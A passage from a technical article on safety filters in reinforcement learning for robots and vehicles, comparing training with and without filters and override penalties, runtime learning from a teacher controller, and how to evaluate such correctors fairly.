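| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 269 | 451 | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1 | 763 | 1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 242 | 349 | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for overrides | 88% | 89% | 1 | 710 | 1 |
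| Filter, training on replacements | 0% | 0% | 371 | 371 | 18 |

*Results of Hamilton and colleagues for docking in two dimensions, using the algorithm PPO and a Simplex filter with a formula for the safe states. Step counts are averages per test.*

Training on the replacement actions failed completely here too. Adding a small penalty for overrides reduced them from 242 per test to about one, and the policy then performed as well without the filter as with it.

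The penalty did not always prevent dependence. With a Simplex filter that simulates its fallback instead of using a formula, policies trained without a penalty docked in 92% of tests with the filter on and 34% with it off. With the penalty, the rates were 73% and 46%. In three dimensions, policies trained with the same filter and penalty docked in 89% of tests with the filter on and 92% with it off. Within one setting, some random seeds led to dependence and others did not, so engineers have to test each finished policy with the filter off.

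Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training without a filter and penalising violations was the most reliable method. If training itself has to be safe, they recommend using a filter and penalising the controller when the filter overrides it.

One of their results differs from that of Phan and colleagues. Policies trained on replacements with the algorithm Soft Actor-Critic kept the pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps without a filter. Staying upright also earned the highest reward in that task, which may be why the policies learned to avoid the limits without a penalty. Training on replacements is therefore risky but does not always fail.

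### Removing the filter after training

*CBF-RL* combines a barrier filter during training with a penalty based on the same barrier. Apart from scaling factors, the penalty term in the reward is

min(ḣ + αh, 0) + exp(−|a − a*|²/σ²) − 1,

where a is the proposed action, a* is the action after filtering, and ḣ is the rate of change of h under the proposed action. The first part measures how far the proposal falls short of the barrier condition. The second part falls from 0 towards −1 as the correction gets larger, at a rate set by σ.

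In the earlier example of the car at a gap of 44 m, h was 4 m, the policy proposed braking at 1 m/s², and the filter required 4 m/s². The proposal gives ḣ = −16 m/s, so with α = 1 per second the first part is −12. With σ = 1 m/s², the second part is almost −1. If the policy learns to propose braking at 4 m/s², both parts are zero.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls.

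| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

*Success rates in 1,000 random environments, as reported in CBF-RL.*

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only a filter did worse than the policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty. Training with a filter can thus make a policy less safe on its own, presumably because the policy had little experience avoiding obstacles without help.

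Most of the safety that remained without the filter came from the penalty. Adding the filter to the penalty raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, which could be chance. The difference was clearer when the researchers disturbed the robot's motion: success was 91.7% with both and 87.6% with the penalty alone. The filter also prevented violations during training, which would matter more on a physical robot.

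Removing the filter raised even the best policy's failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. The filter was therefore still preventing most of the failures in this test, although the paper describes the policy as having internalised the safety constraints. Removing the filter is easier to justify if it is too slow or receives unreliable state estimates, which is the paper's reason for running its humanoid robot without one.

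### When a filter costs no performance

Oh and colleagues proved that a policy trained with a suitable filter can perform as well as the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on after training. The filter leaves a safe policy's actions unchanged, so that policy earns the same reward with or without it. Any other policy becomes safe once the filter corrects its actions. The best reward available with the filter is therefore the best reward that any safe policy can earn. Because the filter follows a fixed rule, the training algorithm can treat it as part of the environment.

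The theorem is compatible with the failures described above, because it concerns the policy and filter together. A policy that holds speed at 40 m can be part of an optimal system if the filter always brakes at that point, but the policy alone would crash.

The proof depends on several assumptions, some of which are easy to meet. Rewards must be bounded, and every training attempt must start in a recoverable state. Other assumptions often fail in practice:

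- **A perfect filter.** The filter must block every action that leaves the recoverable states and leave all other actions unchanged. This requires the exact set of recoverable states, which Oh and colleagues say standard grid methods cannot compute for more than about six continuous state variables. A barrier filter with a low α also fails this condition.
- **Knowledge of the true state.** The filter in the proof acts on the state, but real filters act on measurements that can be wrong.
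- **Unchanging conditions.** The laws of motion, the reward and the filter must stay the same. Brakes wear out, roads freeze, and engineers update filters.
- **Successful training.** The theorem carries over an algorithm's guarantee of finding a nearly optimal policy, but it doesn't supply one. Deep reinforcement learning usually has no such guarantee, and training has to stop at some point.

A filter that wrongly blocks safe actions can reduce performance, because the best action may be among them, while one that wrongly allows unsafe actions breaks the safety guarantee. In experiments with a simulated car, Oh and colleagues used a filter that predicted whether the car could still stop, and recorded no violations during training. A filter that relied only on a neural network's estimate of safety allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with the two comparison methods, which had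 no filter. With either filter, the final policies earned at least as much reward as those from the comparison methods.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the result to games between two robots. In their game, two four-legged robots try to reach opposite ends of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a filter against an opponent that tried to make the robot fail, then trained the playing policy with that filter in place. In simulation, the resulting policies won more often than those from eight other safe training methods.

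The proof for games again requires perfect filters, and it assumes that the opponent also takes only safe actions. An opponent that takes unsafe actions might find a weakness that the theorem does not rule out, although the robot's filter should still keep the robot safe.

### Learning during operation

Overrides during operation can also provide training data, as in Zhou and colleagues' offline repair method. Phan and colleagues use them to retrain a policy while the fallback is in control. A simulator predicts what the policy's action would have done over one step, and the training software records the action with that prediction. An unrecoverable action receives a large penalty, even though the machine never carries it out.

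On the simulated rover, the fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 updates to the policy. The researchers then tested the policy alone from 1,000 starting states. Runs with an unrecoverable proposal had fallen from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target had risen from 865 to 970. Runs that timed out rose from 35 to 50 before falling to 22. Three million further steps of the original training helped less than these updates, probably because the updates came from situations the rover encountered.

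Cao, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Learning Machine*, go further by using the trusted controller's actions as lessons. They call the learning policy the student and the trusted controller the teacher. The system works as follows:

1. Engineers define an ellipse of states, sᵀPs ≤ 1, inside the safety limits. Here s is the deviation from the desired state and the matrix P determines the ellipse's shape.
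2. When the state leaves the ellipse, the teacher takes control for a set number of steps.
3. The teacher computes a linear model of the machine around its current state, and from it a controller that pulls the machine towards a point inside the ellipse. This takes 0.01 to 0.04 seconds.
4. In the student's training data, the software replaces the student's action with the teacher's and recalculates the reward.

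The main part of the reward is the decrease in sᵀPs, so a step that reduces this value from 1.1 to 0.9 adds 0.2 to the reward. The student can therefore learn from the teacher's actions how to return towards the desired state. This may be why learning from replacements works here, although it failed in the experiments of Phan and colleagues and in the docking task. The student is also first trained in a simulator, and a fixed, model-based controller supplies part of its action.

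Cao and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated pole on a cart, with friction outside the range used in training and random disturbances to the commands. In the two examples shown, the cart and pole stayed within their limits from the first episode, but they did not in versions without a teacher or with a conventional fixed fallback. After five episodes, the student could keep them within the limits from ten random starts with the teacher switched off. After about 15 episodes, the teacher rarely had to intervene.

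The next experiment used the method on a real four-legged robot that had trained in simulation at 0.6 m/s and now had to walk at 0.35 m/s. A policy trained with varied friction and delays broke the limits on speed or body height in its first 15-second episode, whether or not it continued learning. The robot with the teacher stayed within the limits, and after 20 episodes, or five minutes of walking, the student could do so alone. The robot also withstood kicks, pushes and sudden loads of about 4 lb. Much of this evidence is example trajectories and videos instead of failure counts over many trials, so it shows that the method can work but not how often it fails.

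The researchers say that the method tolerates "unknown unknowns", but their proof covers only some of these. The proof assumes that there is a known bound on how quickly the linear model's error can change near the current state, and that the sensors, motors and computer work correctly. Like offline repair, the method needs access to the policy's weights. Because the policy keeps changing, earlier test results no longer apply to it, so the safety case has to depend on the teacher and the switching rule.

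### How to measure a corrector

A fair evaluation has to report violations, overrides, task success and delay together, for the same policy with and without the filter. Otherwise, a filter could score well on collisions by never letting the car move, or on delay by never intervening.

A trial should count as a success only if the machine also stayed safe. In the docking tests, the policy trained with a filter but no penalty docked 83% of the time when run without a filter, but it violated the safety constraints in two-thirds of its steps. Römer and colleagues report "safe success", the share of trials that complete the task without any violation. Across their real-world tests, policies without a filter had a success rate of 79% and a safe success rate of zero. With their filter, both rates were 80%.

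The override rate should be read together with the size of the corrections, as the example of the car at its speed limit shows. A lower rate is also not always better. In the docking tests with the filter on, the policy with about one override took 710 steps per test, while the policy with 242 overrides took 349. Travelling exactly at the speed limit from a typical starting distance of 125 m would take about 310 steps, so the filter was keeping the second policy close to the fastest approach allowed. However, that policy's safety depended almost entirely on the filter.

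Delay includes both the computing time per step and the extra time to finish the task. Averages over successful trials alone can be misleading because they leave out the time spent on failed ones. In the block-sorting task, successful trials took about 10% longer with the barrier filter (35.8 seconds) than with the path-following filter (32.6 seconds), but the barrier filter led to far more failures. If failed trials took as long as successful ones, the robot would need about 83 seconds per completed task with the barrier filter and 41 seconds with the path-following filter.

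Comparisons between correctors also need the same starting states, several random seeds and equal tuning effort for each method. Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe reinforcement learning and found that some had given only the safe method easier starting states or better-tuned settings. Once they removed such advantages, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.
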